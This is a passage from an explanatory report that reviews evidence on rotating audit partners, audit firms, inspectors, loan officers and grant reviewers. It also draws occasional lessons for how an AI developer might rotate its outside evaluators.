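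About 38% of partner changes within a firm happened before the five-year limit. Some were due to ordinary causes such as retirement or promotion. Unexplained changes were more likely after a restatement or an adverse inspection, so audit firms or their clients seem to have removed some partners whose work was poor. Partners who reached their fifth year may therefore have been better than average, which could hide a decline in quality over a partner's tenure. However, the main results barely changed when the researchers allowed separately for early departures, so this selection probably does not explain the lack of a visible decline.

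The fresh-look effect was stronger when more of the team changed. Most of the extra restatement announcements came after a new lead partner arrived with a new reviewing partner or senior manager. These teams were also more willing to flag weak financial controls. But they had lost more of the people who knew where to look for problems, and the accounts they approved were more likely to need restating later.

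### Other records of partner changes

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020) had no access to confidential data for *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, so they searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for the rare cases in which a company disclosed that its audit partner had reached the legal limit. They found 171 and compared each company's accounts in the one or two years before the change with those in the one or two years after.

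The researchers found no improvement on any measure. The only statistically significant result was that published accounts were somewhat more likely to contain a serious error in the first year or years after a change of partner, especially when the audit firm itself was fairly new to the client. CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation* (2020) reported that the researchers urged caution because the sample was small and serious errors are rare. Companies that disclose partner changes also tend to be larger than the average listed company and to have kept their audit firm for longer.

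A 2014 study by Litt and colleagues also found worse accounts after partner rotation in the United States. But the researchers could not see when partners changed, so they assumed every partner served a full five years after a company hired a new audit firm. Since more than a third of partner changes come early, many of the rotations they studied probably happened in different years than they assumed.

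The largest recent study comes from Australia, where audit reports have carried the partner's name since the 1970s. Biswas and colleagues examined 25,756 company-years from 2004 to 2023, including 1,573 partner changes at the five-year limit. The size of accruals did not change significantly after a compulsory rotation or in any later year of the new partner's term. The result held for clients of both large and small audit firms, whereas most American evidence concerns the largest ones.

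The Australian figures are noisy, however, so a modest change in audit quality would be hard to detect. More than two-thirds of the company-years showed a loss, and total accruals averaged about a fifth of assets, compared with 8% in the American sample. Few partners came near the limit. The average partner had served 2.35 years, and 77% of partner changes within a firm came early.

Investors may value a new partner even when the accounts are no better. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation and earnings informativeness in the bond market*, Xiao and Qin (2025) found that bond prices responded more strongly to company earnings in the years just after a compulsory change of partner. The effect came mostly from bad news, and was larger at small companies and where the new partner knew the industry better than the old one. This is mainly evidence about independence in appearance, because bond prices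 reflect how much investors trust the accounts, not whether that trust is justified.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that the legal systems differ. An American auditor who misses a serious error risks a lawsuit and an adverse inspection, and analysts study the accounts of large companies closely. These pressures may keep a partner alert whether or not a successor is coming. Chinese partners sign audit reports in their own names, so an error found by a successor could damage the partner's reputation as well as the firm's.

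The American experiment in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn, 2014) fits this account. Auditors who were about to leave a client put less effort into it, and planned to spend more of their time on documentation and less on reviewing the accounts. They proposed corrections of the same size as other auditors did, whereas Chinese partners made corrections more often in their last year. But Winn told the auditors about the error, so the experiment could not show whether departing partners search harder for errors.

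Public signatures cannot be the whole explanation. Partners also sign in their own names in Australia and Taiwan, yet neither the Australian study nor a 2009 study of Taiwan by Chi and colleagues found that accruals improved after compulsory rotation. Both studies, like most of the American tests, used published accounts, whereas Lennox and colleagues counted errors that auditors caught.

The choice of measure explains the pattern better. Restatement announcements also depend on someone catching an error, and they rose after partner changes in the American data. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found the same in 2017 in a smaller American sample, built from partner names in companies' letters to the SEC. New partners seem to catch some inherited errors, but the accounts they later approve are no more accurate on average. This would happen if the benefit of a newcomer's fresh view were roughly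 offset by the harm from knowing less about the client.

The findings also conflict for a statistical reason. Gipper and colleagues' main test of quality fitted a straight line through the five years of a partner's term. If auditors do their best work in the first and last years, as the Chinese study suggests, that line could be flat even though quality varied. The Australian researchers compared the years one by one and found no such pattern, although their only measure was accruals.

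An AI developer that adopted a five-year limit could not assume that the quality of its reviews would stay steady over those years, as audit quality did in the American data. The American audit partners faced lawsuits, and government inspectors visited their firms every year.

### Shadowing

Audit firms also try to prevent a visible drop in quality when partners rotate. The incoming partner often shadows the outgoing one before taking over, and at large clients preparation can begin two years ahead. For *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations*, Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 American partners about rotation. They note that the rules limit how long a partner can serve but leave firms free to manage the handover. Biswas and colleagues report from the same interviews that five of the largest firms introduce the successor early as a "relationship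 partner" with no power over decisions.

Gipper and colleagues found signs of shadowing in partners' recorded hours. Lead partners spent about 15% less time on a client in their fifth year than in their third, yet the hours of all partners together rose by about 2.5%, mainly at larger companies. The obvious explanation is that a successor was already at work. This evidence is indirect because the two sets of figures cover different years, 2012 to 2014 for lead partners and 2008 to 2011 for all partners. Hours in the new partner's first year also fit this explanation. New lead partners at smaller companies worked about 6% more hours in their first year than in their third, while those at larger companies, where shadowing seems to be common, did not put in extra hours.

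Shadowing could explain much of the flat line. American partners told Daugherty and colleagues in 2012 that they need up to three years to understand a new client fully. A successor who shadows the current partner does some of that learning before signing an audit. Audit teams also work longer hours in the first two years after a change of partner.

A long handover may weaken the fresh look, because a successor who spends a year or two beside the outgoing partner hears that partner's reasons for accepting each disputed item before judging it independently. The successor also gets to know the client's managers before the five-year count begins, so a five-year term may mean nearly seven years of contact. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, similarly suggests that gradual staff changes may limit a new partner's influence.

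Mattocks, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied Australian partners who returned to a former client after a time-out period. They found some evidence that longer absences were associated with better audits after the partner returned, but also with worse audits during the absence. The first result supports the idea that a partner's ties to a client take time to weaken. The second suggests that the handover did not pass on everything the absent partner knew.

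### What a five-year limit hides

If audit quality does not fall over a partner's five years, familiarity might be harmless, or the limit might be short enough to prevent the harm. We cannot tell which from data collected under the limit, because no partner in the data serves for ten years.

Suppose again, using the invented numbers from the earlier worked example, that the chance of reporting a detected problem falls by 0.04 a year and that shadowing gives the new auditor a good start. The chance of detecting a problem levels off at 0.835.

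| Year of service | Detection | Reporting | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.656 |
| 7 | 0.835 | 0.71 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 0.59 | 0.493 |

The auditor becomes steadily less willing to report problems from the start, but growing knowledge of the client offsets this at first. Quality in year five is slightly higher than in year one, so a researcher with five years of data would find no decline. Once the auditor has little left to learn, quality drops quickly, and by year ten it is a quarter below its year-five level.

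The limit also changes how partners behave during their terms. A partner who knows a colleague will take over in two years has less reason to build relationships with the client's managers than one who expects to stay for twenty. The fifth year of a limited term is therefore a poor guide to the fifth year of an open-ended one. Researchers would need data on similar companies without the limit to measure the limit's effect, and none of these studies has it.

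Because quality stayed level, Biswas and colleagues conclude that the Australian policy is effective, but their data are equally consistent with a policy that makes no difference. Gipper and colleagues are more careful. They write that their result does not show that five years is the best limit, and they add that a longer term might work as well at lower cost.

Most evidence on longer service predates the limits. In Australia, Carey and Simnett found in 2006 that partners with more than seven years' service were less likely to warn that a company might fail, and that their clients were more likely to meet or beat earnings targets. The decline in quality was concentrated outside the six largest audit firms. In Taiwan, Chi and Huang found in 2005 that quality rose at first and began to fall after about five years, much as in the table. But Chen and colleagues, also studying Taiwan, found in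 2008 that abnormal accruals shrank as partners served longer. In a small American study that year, Manry and colleagues found the same at small clients whose partners had served for more than seven years.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Long service would look harmful if companies tended to keep lenient partners, and it would look safe if audit firms tended to leave partners with clients that caused no trouble.

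New data will not easily settle the matter. Ryken, Radich and Fargher, in *Audit partner rotation*, found that Australia's rules significantly reduced the number of long-serving partners, whom researchers most need to observe. In countries with a seven-year limit, researchers can observe partners for two more years, but in the European Union the audit firm must rotate too, which makes the effects of the two rules hard to separate. In Italy, for example, Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, linked lower audit quality to partners whose terms would be cut short by their firm's departure.

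## Company audit records: changing the audit firm

Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, note that a new partner from the same audit firm keeps most of the old team, the firm's methods and the working papers from earlier years. A new firm brings its own people and methods, and the old firm's commercial tie to the client ends. If whole firms, and not just individual partners, become too familiar with their clients, replacing the firm should improve audits more than replacing the partner.

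Changing the audit firm probably also means losing more knowledge, because everyone who knew the client leaves at once. European records suggest that new firms look at different things, but there is little evidence that the accounts they approve are more accurate.

### Losing everyone at once

Some evidence on the loss of knowledge comes from audits that two partners sign. According to *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025), audit quality was lower when both partners left together, mainly in the first year afterwards, and consistently higher when they left at different times. Changing the audit firm removes both partners and the staff below them.

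Changing audit firms can also harm the audits of other clients. An American thesis, *Effects of new clients on the audit quality*, uses filings from 2017 to 2021 that name the partner on each audit. When partners took on a new client, the accounts of their existing clients became less reliable. This effect came from changes of audit firm, not changes of partner within a firm. This is probably because a partner who takes over within a firm can rely on a team that already knows the client, while a partner whose firm is new to the client has no such team and so has less attention left for other audits.

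### Dutch companies that changed early

Many Dutch companies changed audit firm before any law forced them to. The Netherlands adopted an eight-year limit in 2012, to apply from 2014, but postponed it to 2016 and then dropped it in favour of the European Union's ten-year limit. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) examined the annual reports of 114 companies listed in Amsterdam for 2012 to 2016 and found that 74 changed audit firm at least once in that period.

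The researchers tracked seven signs that an auditor might be acting independently, such as a critical audit opinion, late accounts or a change in accounting methods. Only one, a company issuing a profit warning or writing down the value of its assets, varied significantly with a change of firm. The odds of this in the old firm's last year were about a third of those in ordinary years. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a departing auditor gains little by pleasing the client.

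This is weak evidence that departing auditors become lenient. The whole sample contained only 48 such warnings and write-downs, and many may have had nothing to do with the auditor. The odds were almost as low in the new firm's first year, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. With seven signs compared across three kinds of year, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

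De Jong and colleagues also conclude that errors are more likely in first-year audits, based on a 2017 survey of auditors, companies, regulators and users of accounts rather than a count of errors. In the survey, 57% agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in a new firm's first year, and 18% disagreed. Some auditors' published reports lend this view a little support. In at least 17 first-year audits (23%), the new auditor listed its being the first year among the most significant matters in the audit, usually because the auditor had to get to know the company.

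Two-thirds of respondents nevertheless wanted a maximum term for audit firms, and 70% thought the European rules helped to address the familiarity threat. But only 39% thought the rules improved audit quality, and only 27% believed that a new firm was more independent in its first year.

The outgoing firm must prepare a handover file for its successor. More respondents asked for improvements to this file than to any other part of the transition, although one warned that a heavily regulated handover would undermine the new firm's fresh view. A company can also use the change to weaken its audit. De Jong and colleagues found at least one company that used it to cut the audits of its subsidiaries to the legal minimum.

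### New firms raise new topics

Federsel tested more directly whether newcomers look at different things. Since the European reform, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers have had to publish their "key audit matters", the issues that needed most attention during the audit. A typical example is whether a company has overvalued a business it bought. Federsel compared each company's list from one year to the next and counted the topics that auditors added, kept and dropped. The sample covered 6,103 company-years at non-financial companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022.

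The topics changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only slightly when a new partner did. This pattern was the same whether the law required the change or the company chose it. Federsel cites a South African study by Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun that also found new topics after changes of firm but not after changes of partner.

The effect appeared only in the year of the change, so by this measure a firm that may stay for ten years raises new topics in only one of them. Those topics are not necessarily better. Audit firms standardise their work, so a new firm may replace its predecessor's usual list with its own. The previous auditor may also have thoroughly examined a topic that is new to the list, without naming it among the most significant.

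### Italian evidence that credits the partner

Since 1975, Italy has limited audit firms to nine years with a listed company. In 2006 it added a six-year limit for partners. Using Italian data from 2006 to 2012, Horton and colleagues estimated how much audit quality changed with a new partner, and whether changing the firm had any further effect.

The study measured audit quality by looking for signs that managers had manipulated profits, including abnormal accruals and revenue that the company's circumstances did not explain. These measures were 26% to 36% lower after a change of partner. A change of firm brought no additional improvement. Changing firms also did little for quality before 2006, when Italy required rotation of firms but not partners.

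Investors seemed to agree. Share returns followed reported profits more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm. A closer link suggests greater trust in the figures. The difference disappeared in a comparison of only the year of a change with the year before it.

Horton and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a new partner improves the audit, but the disruption of changing firms cancels the gain. If so, Italy could drop firm rotation and lose nothing. The other is that partner rotation works in Italy because firms must rotate too. Partners may take more care because a rival firm will eventually take over the audit. In the United States, where firms don't have to rotate, Gipper and colleagues found little change in quality over a partner's term, which fits the second explanation. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Italy never had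 a period when only partners rotated, which could have settled the question.

### Why these two studies disagree

Federsel concludes that a new audit firm brings a fresh look, while Horton and colleagues conclude that a new partner leads to better accounts. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Federsel measures what auditors wrote about, while Horton and colleagues measure the profits that companies reported after the audit.

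A new firm can raise new topics but still know too little about the company to find the errors in them. A new partner can challenge a manager's estimate without changing the list of topics, especially if the firm writes its reports in a standard way. The firm's internal quality reviewer also checks the list, which may limit how much one partner can change it.

Differences in time and place may explain the disagreement better than the threat of a rival firm. That threat existed in Italy, but most companies in Federsel's sample also faced compulsory firm rotation. Italy's partner limit was new in 2006, and Italian companies may not be typical of Europe. The Italian study also relies on indirect signs of manipulation, so the large improvement it found after partner changes is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

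For an AI developer, hiring a different outside evaluator is closer to changing the audit firm, while appointing a new head of an internal testing team is closer to changing the partner. Federsel's results suggest that a new evaluator would examine different risks, but they do not show that it would find more of the dangers that matter.

### When two limits leave a short last term

If a country limits the terms of both audit partners and audit firms, the last partner can have little time with the client. Italy raised its partner limit to seven years in 2013 but kept the nine-year limit for firms. If the first partner serves the full seven years, the next has only two before the firm must leave.

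| Rules | Firm's limit | Partner's limit | Years left for the second partner if the first serves a full term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2006 to 2012 | 9 years | 6 years | 3 |
| Italy, since 2013 | 9 years | 7 years | 2 |
| European Union default | 10 years | 7 years | 3 |
| Netherlands | 10 years | 5 years | 5 |

Mazza and colleagues linked these short last terms to lower audit quality, which they judged by the companies' financial reporting. The comparison is useful because two legal limits together determine how long the partner can stay, so a short term need not reflect a quarrel with the client or poor work by the partner.

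EUTRUST, a European-funded project on audit policy in Ukraine, summarizes the research in *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, which gives three reasons for the result. A partner who will soon leave has less incentive to study the client's business and less time to learn what is missing from the predecessor's files. The partner may also expect less scrutiny of decisions made near the end if the next partner is not yet closely involved.

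That last reason does not fit well with the idea that a rival firm's arrival makes partners more careful. Other Italian evidence also suggests that auditors take more care towards the end of their time with a client. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) studied Italian companies, which appointed audit firms for three years at a time and could renew the appointment twice. A firm in its first or second term had a reason to please the client, but a firm in its third could not be reappointed. On a measure based on accruals, auditors became more conservative in the third term, insisting on more cautious figures.

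Another Italian study, summarised by Bocconi University, found no sign that departing firms did worse work in their final year. The incoming firms spent 17% more hours on the first engagement than on continuing ones and charged lower fees, but rotation did not improve audit quality.

These findings could both hold if a firm becomes stricter when it has no further contract to win, but a partner who joins the audit near the end knows too little to use that freedom well. More cautious figures are also not always more accurate, so the two studies may partly be measuring different things. Either way, a short last term for a partner is avoidable. The Dutch limits leave room for two full partner terms before the firm must leave. An AI developer that limited both how long individual evaluators serve and how long it contracts with their organisation could match the two limits in the same way.

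### Four firms still dominate

The European Union also hoped that compulsory rotation would help smaller audit firms compete with the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Rotation needs competition because a company that must leave one firm has to find another that can do the work. If only four firms can audit a large multinational, it has at most three replacements, and some of those may be unavailable because they sell it other services.

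*EU Statutory Audit Reform* (Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, measured concentration in the EU audit market from 2013 to 2017. It mainly used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four firms of equal size. The figures below are weighted averages across member states.

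| Measure | All listed companies, 2013 | All listed companies, 2017 | Financial companies, 2013 | Financial companies, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.269 | 0.261 | 0.387 | 0.344 |
| Big Four's combined share | 91.2% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 87.0% |
| Share of the firm that led the market in 2013 | 38.9% | 34.8% | 49.4% | 33.1% |

Audit market concentration barely changed overall, but it fell noticeably among banks, insurers and other financial companies. It also fell in countries that applied firm rotation strictly, but hardly moved in those that allowed long extensions. This pattern is consistent with rotation helping smaller firms, although other differences between the countries could also explain it.

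About 12% of companies changed auditors in 2017, up from 6% in 2014. Most moved between firms of the same type. Those that left the Big Four for a smaller firm were small companies, with a median audit fee of €58,000 in 2017, compared with €256,000 for companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another. Some of the decline in the leaders' shares may also be a statistical effect. Willekens and colleagues tracked the firm that led each country in 2013, and a firm picked at its peak is likely to lose share with or without a reform.

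The data include only one full year after the reform took effect in 2016, and companies with the longest-serving auditors had until 2020 or 2023 to change. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (Ennis, 2026) uses three comparisons to estimate the effect: companies without public shareholders, which did not have to rotate; the United States, which considered and rejected the rule; and Italy, which had required rotation since 1975. The estimated reduction in concentration was "limited or absent". These comparisons provide better evidence about cause than the earlier before-and-after figures, and they suggest that rotation did little to open the market.

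One reason may be that large audits need offices in many countries and staff who can meet heavy regulatory requirements. Rotation gives smaller firms more chances to bid, but not the offices or staff. De Jong and colleagues report that in the Netherlands, Grant Thornton and Accon AVM stopped auditing listed companies and other public-interest entities in 2019, and that Baker Tilly announced it would follow.

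### Countries that rejected or abandoned the rule

In August 2011, the PCAOB proposed to consider compulsory firm rotation in the United States. Companies, their audit committees and accounting firms opposed it, and critics argued that the cost would outweigh any benefit. In July 2013, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 (*Journal of Accountancy*) for a bill that would have barred the regulator from requiring companies to use different auditors on a rotating basis (*House Report 113-142*). The Senate had not taken up the matter by then.

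The regulator gave up the project without waiting for a law. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* reports that the regulator's chairman, James Doty, told an SEC meeting in early February 2014 that it was no longer actively pursuing the project. Posner's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation* adds that the subject stayed on the regulator's list of activities and that Doty still intended to examine what affects independence. Political opposition therefore ended the American proposal before anyone could test it. Austria, the Czech Republic and Spain had each required firm rotation but soon abandoned it, as Federsel notes.

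South Africa went further than the United States but later reversed course. In June 2017 its audit regulator, the IRBA, published a rule barring firms from auditing the same company for more than ten years, due to take effect on 1 April 2023. The regulator noted that some firms had audited the same company for 80 to 114 years. It also worried that finance chiefs, who strongly influence the choice of auditor, often came from the same few audit firms. A local accountants' association challenged the rule in court.

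On 31 May 2023, in *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board*, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa set the rule aside because the regulator lacked the legal power to make it. The law allowed the regulator to set standards of competence, ethics and conduct for auditors, and the court held that a ban on reappointing a firm was not such a standard. The court did not decide whether rotation improves audits.

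Kgwete (2026), in *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers*, criticises the judgment for not explaining why the regulator's duty to protect the public did not cover the rule. Kgwete also points out that South African company law already restricts a company's choice of auditor by limiting individual auditors to five consecutive years. Moonstone's *End of compulsory audit firm rotation rule ‘poses minimal threat’* explains that this limit survived the ruling.

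By the time of the judgment, 91% of South Africa's listed companies had already changed audit firms, according to CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!*. As in the Netherlands, the prospect of a rule was enough to make many companies end long relationships with their auditors, even though the rule did not last.

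## Inspectors, lenders and peer reviewers: what happens when the same person returns

A team audits a large company, and the published accounts rarely show what any one person noticed or let pass. But with restaurant inspectors, factory auditors, bank loan officers and scientific reviewers, researchers can often see who made a judgment, whether that person had dealt with the same party before, and sometimes whether the judgment turned out to be right.

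Inspectors who return to a restaurant or factory report fewer problems than inspectors who are new to it. At one bank, loan officers held back bad news about their borrowers until a successor was due. But rotation made lending worse at another bank, where successors had no way to check the previous officer's work. Scientific reviewers favoured research close to their own, but they also judged it most accurately.

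### Repeat visits to restaurants and factories

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that new inspectors at Florida restaurants reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had noted on a second visit.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a smaller effect in factories. Brands that buy goods abroad hire "social auditors" to check working conditions at their suppliers. The researchers obtained records of 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Most of the factories made clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. Auditors answered yes or no to a fixed list of possible violations, such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked emergency exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

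Audit teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before recorded about 6.2 violations, 4% fewer than teams with no returning member. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between good and bad factories could not produce this result. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories fix some of the problems that auditors point out, and returning auditors would otherwise have looked lenient simply because they arrived later. A factory's second audit recorded nearly one violation fewer than its first, and its fourth recorded nearly three fewer.

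The same records show how familiarity compares with other influences on an audit:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (about 0.3) |
| The factory or its agent paid for the audit, not the buyer | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 2% more (about 0.14) |
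| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more (about 0.35) |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more (nearly 0.5) |

Who paid the auditor mattered about twice as much as familiarity, which is consistent with the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors. Two extra training courses were associated with a rise in recorded violations about as large as the fall associated with a returning auditor.

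*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of studies of financial auditors and other private monitors, likewise lists a longstanding relationship among the conditions that tend to make monitors more lenient.

### Fresh eyes or stricter habits

A newcomer may find more problems because they look harder or because their standards are stricter. If one restaurant inspector usually records eight violations and another usually records ten, replacing the first with the second adds two to the count even if both pay equal attention. Over many changes of inspector, these differences should mostly cancel out, since strict inspectors also hand over to lenient ones.

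Differences in inspectors' priorities would not cancel out. A restaurant that knows its inspector always checks the fridges will keep them cold. If the next inspector cares more about hand-washing, they may find problems that have been there for years, even if they are no more alert than the last one.

Jin and Lee therefore controlled for each inspector's own criteria, which left the increase of 13% to 18%. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones. The increase is good evidence for a fresh-look effect, but they inferred the difference in attention from the pattern of reports. An inspector who noticed just as much on the second visit, but had come to like the owner and left a few problems out of the report, would produce similar numbers.

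If attention is the cause, the benefit may fade as early as the newcomer's second visit, because the place is no longer new to them. A regulator could then keep the benefit only by changing inspectors often. That may be practical for restaurant inspections, since kitchens have much in common, but it would be far harder in company auditing, where newcomers have much more to learn.

The factory study deals with differences in strictness less directly. Short and colleagues controlled for auditors' experience, training, age and gender, but did not give each auditor a separate baseline. If lenient auditors returned to the same factories more often, some of the 4% would reflect their usual leniency. The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, which makes such a pattern less likely. The result also held when the researchers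 left out each factory's first audit, which could not have included a returning auditor.

The researchers could not identify why returning auditors recorded less. Auditors may recheck the areas they highlighted last time and overlook new ones. They may come to see matters as the managers they audit do, or managers who know them may feel bold enough to pressure or bribe them. A more ordinary possibility is that returning auditors find less because they work faster. Managers at auditing firms said that sending someone back could make an audit faster and cheaper.

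More recorded violations do not always mean a better inspection, either. The factory count gives poor first-aid supplies the same weight as child labour. A newcomer might record several trivial violations while a returning auditor concentrates on one that could kill someone. Neither the factory study nor the restaurant figures can rule this out.

Auditing experience had the opposite effect from experience of a particular factory. Teams recorded more violations when their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, although each extra year added less than the one before. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn techniques with experience, such as how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the audit. An organisation that moves an experienced reviewer to a different site keeps this general skill and loses only what the reviewer knew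 about the old site. If rotation pushes experienced people out of reviewing altogether, the organisation loses the general skill too.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

At a large multinational bank in Argentina, each loan officer advised on how much to lend to a group of small and medium-sized companies, then rated each company's risk every month. The officers were so reporting on the results of their own advice. Bank policy recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years.

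*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used a bank's internal records to follow 1,248 companies and 100 loan officers from December 1997 to December 2004. Its main tests of the ratings stop at the end of 2001 because comparable data from other banks were then unavailable for over a year. Their 2010 article reports the same central result, that officers who expected rotation gave more accurate reports containing more bad news.

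The researchers judged the ratings by how well they predicted default. On the bank's scale, 1 was the safest grade, so companies rated 2 should default more often than companies rated 1. To separate a change in the officer's reporting from a change in the company's health, they accounted for the ratings that other banks gave the same company in the same month.

At the end of an officer's first year with a company, companies rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months than companies rated 1. This difference had disappeared by the end of the second year, but reached 28 points by the end of the third, when rotation was close. Officers also became too optimistic in their ratings during the first two years, then lost that optimism in the third.

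Learning about borrowers does not explain why the officers' accuracy declined and then suddenly recovered, because learning would have improved it steadily. Of the relationships that lasted 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months, but officers who kept their companies beyond that point had also started to give more accurate ratings. This suggests that the prospect of rotation was enough to improve accuracy, even when no new officer arrived.

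Officers seem to have withheld information rather than stopped collecting it. They also had to gather financial statements, repayment records and details of collateral, which a computer turned into a separate rating, and the accuracy of those ratings showed no similar pattern. In DeAngelo's terms, reporting had fallen more than detection. However, the computer used only information that others could verify, so an officer might have kept collecting the paperwork while asking the company's owner fewer awkward questions.

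### Why the officers hid bad news

Admitting that a borrower was in trouble could harm an officer's career. Officers who downgraded a company in their third year with it later managed 15% fewer companies. If a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the previous officer's career was two to four times greater. Officers who downgraded a company in their first six months suffered no such penalty, because they were not responsible for its condition.

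A simple version of the researchers' model shows when it pays to confess. Suppose a skilled officer makes a sound loan 80% of the time and notices trouble in a bad loan 75% of the time. For an unskilled officer, these figures are 20% and 25%. The bank starts by thinking the officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and expects officers to report any trouble they notice. An officer now learns that a loan has gone bad. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model:

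| What the officer does | What happens next | Bank's estimate of the chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the problem | Nothing further | 43% |
| Hides it, with no successor coming | Nobody finds out | 52% |
| Hides it, with a successor coming | The successor reports it | 8% |
| Hides it, with a successor coming | The successor misses it | 62% |

Rotation deters the officer from hiding a problem only if the successor is likely enough to find it. With no successor, the officer looks better by hiding the problem. If a successor has an even chance of noticing it, hiding leads to an average estimate of 35%, so the officer does better to report it. If the chance is only one in ten, the average rises to 49% and the officer again does better to hide it.

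The model also explains why officers stayed quiet in the second year. A struggling company may recover before the successor arrives, so an officer has reason to wait. As the handover approaches, a recovery in time becomes less likely.

This is strong evidence that expecting a successor can make people more honest. But the officers were protecting their own reputations, which is closer to what IESBA calls self-interest and self-review, and they were not necessarily too fond of their borrowers. Officers in the oldest quarter, whose reputations were better established, did not change their reporting as rotation approached. If friendship with borrowers had been the main problem, there would be no obvious reason for older officers to be immune.

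As with the audit limits, we cannot tell from the records whether three years was the best choice. Officers gave poor information for much of the second year, but the bank would have lost some of their knowledge of borrowers if it had rotated them more often.

### When a successor cannot check the work

Rotation had the opposite effect on farm loans at a government-owned bank in India. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied crop loans that farmers had to repay in full after 12 months. The bank moved its loan officers to another branch after about three years, so officers could predict which loans would fall due after they left.

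Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. The increase was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Officers seem to have taken less care with loans that someone else would have to collect.

The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so officers relied on impressions of their honesty and local connections. When a loan went bad, a successor could not tell whether the first officer had judged carefully or had hardly looked. The same uncertainty let the successor blame a default on the original decision to lend, so both officers had less reason to work hard.

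A newcomer's inexperience or the loss of a relationship between officer and farmer could also explain the defaults. To test this, Bhowal and colleagues looked at loans that should have passed to a successor but stayed with the original officer, who remained longer than planned. These loans also did worse than loans made earlier in an officer's term. Since the same officer handled them throughout, the problem probably began with the decision to lend.

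Near the end of their terms, officers became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted on a previous loan from the bank. A previous default was the one fact that a successor could easily check. Bhowal and colleagues see this caution as the disciplining effect that Hertzberg and colleagues found in Argentina, where borrowers had financial documents and made interest payments before the loan fell due.

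One study measures the accuracy of reports on existing loans, and the other measures the quality of new loans. Even so, the availability of evidence is a convincing explanation for the contrast. It also fits the experiment in which departing audit partners made less effort unless they expected an inspection.

An AI developer that rotated its evaluators would therefore need to keep test results, model transcripts and written reasons for each decision in a form a successor could examine. If an evaluator left only a verbal assurance that a model seemed safe, the successor would be in much the same position as the Indian loan officer.

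### Reviewers who know the subject best

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks committees of working scientists to score grant applications. Scientists who work on an applicant's subject can judge the proposal well, but they may also want that subject to receive more money.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft (Li, 2013) describes how the method separates the two effects using almost 100,000 applications.

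Bias helps every application in a reviewer's area, good or bad, while expertise helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones because the reviewer can tell them apart. On a graph of the chance of funding against application quality, bias would raise the whole line and expertise would make it steeper.

To make that distinction, Li needed to know the quality of both rejected and successful applications. Applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if they receive no money. Li matched the titles of applications to articles by the same scientists and counted how often other researchers cited those articles. The count included only articles that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them.

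Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists are cited more often, a simple comparison might have made reviewers seem to prefer familiar work when they actually preferred good work.

Li used the structure of the committees to get round this problem. Each had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary members. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members had more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers. For example, one applicant might have been cited by two permanent members and another by two temporary members. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that applicants in such pairs were of statistically similar quality, so a difference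 in their success probably came from the influence of the reviewers who knew their work.

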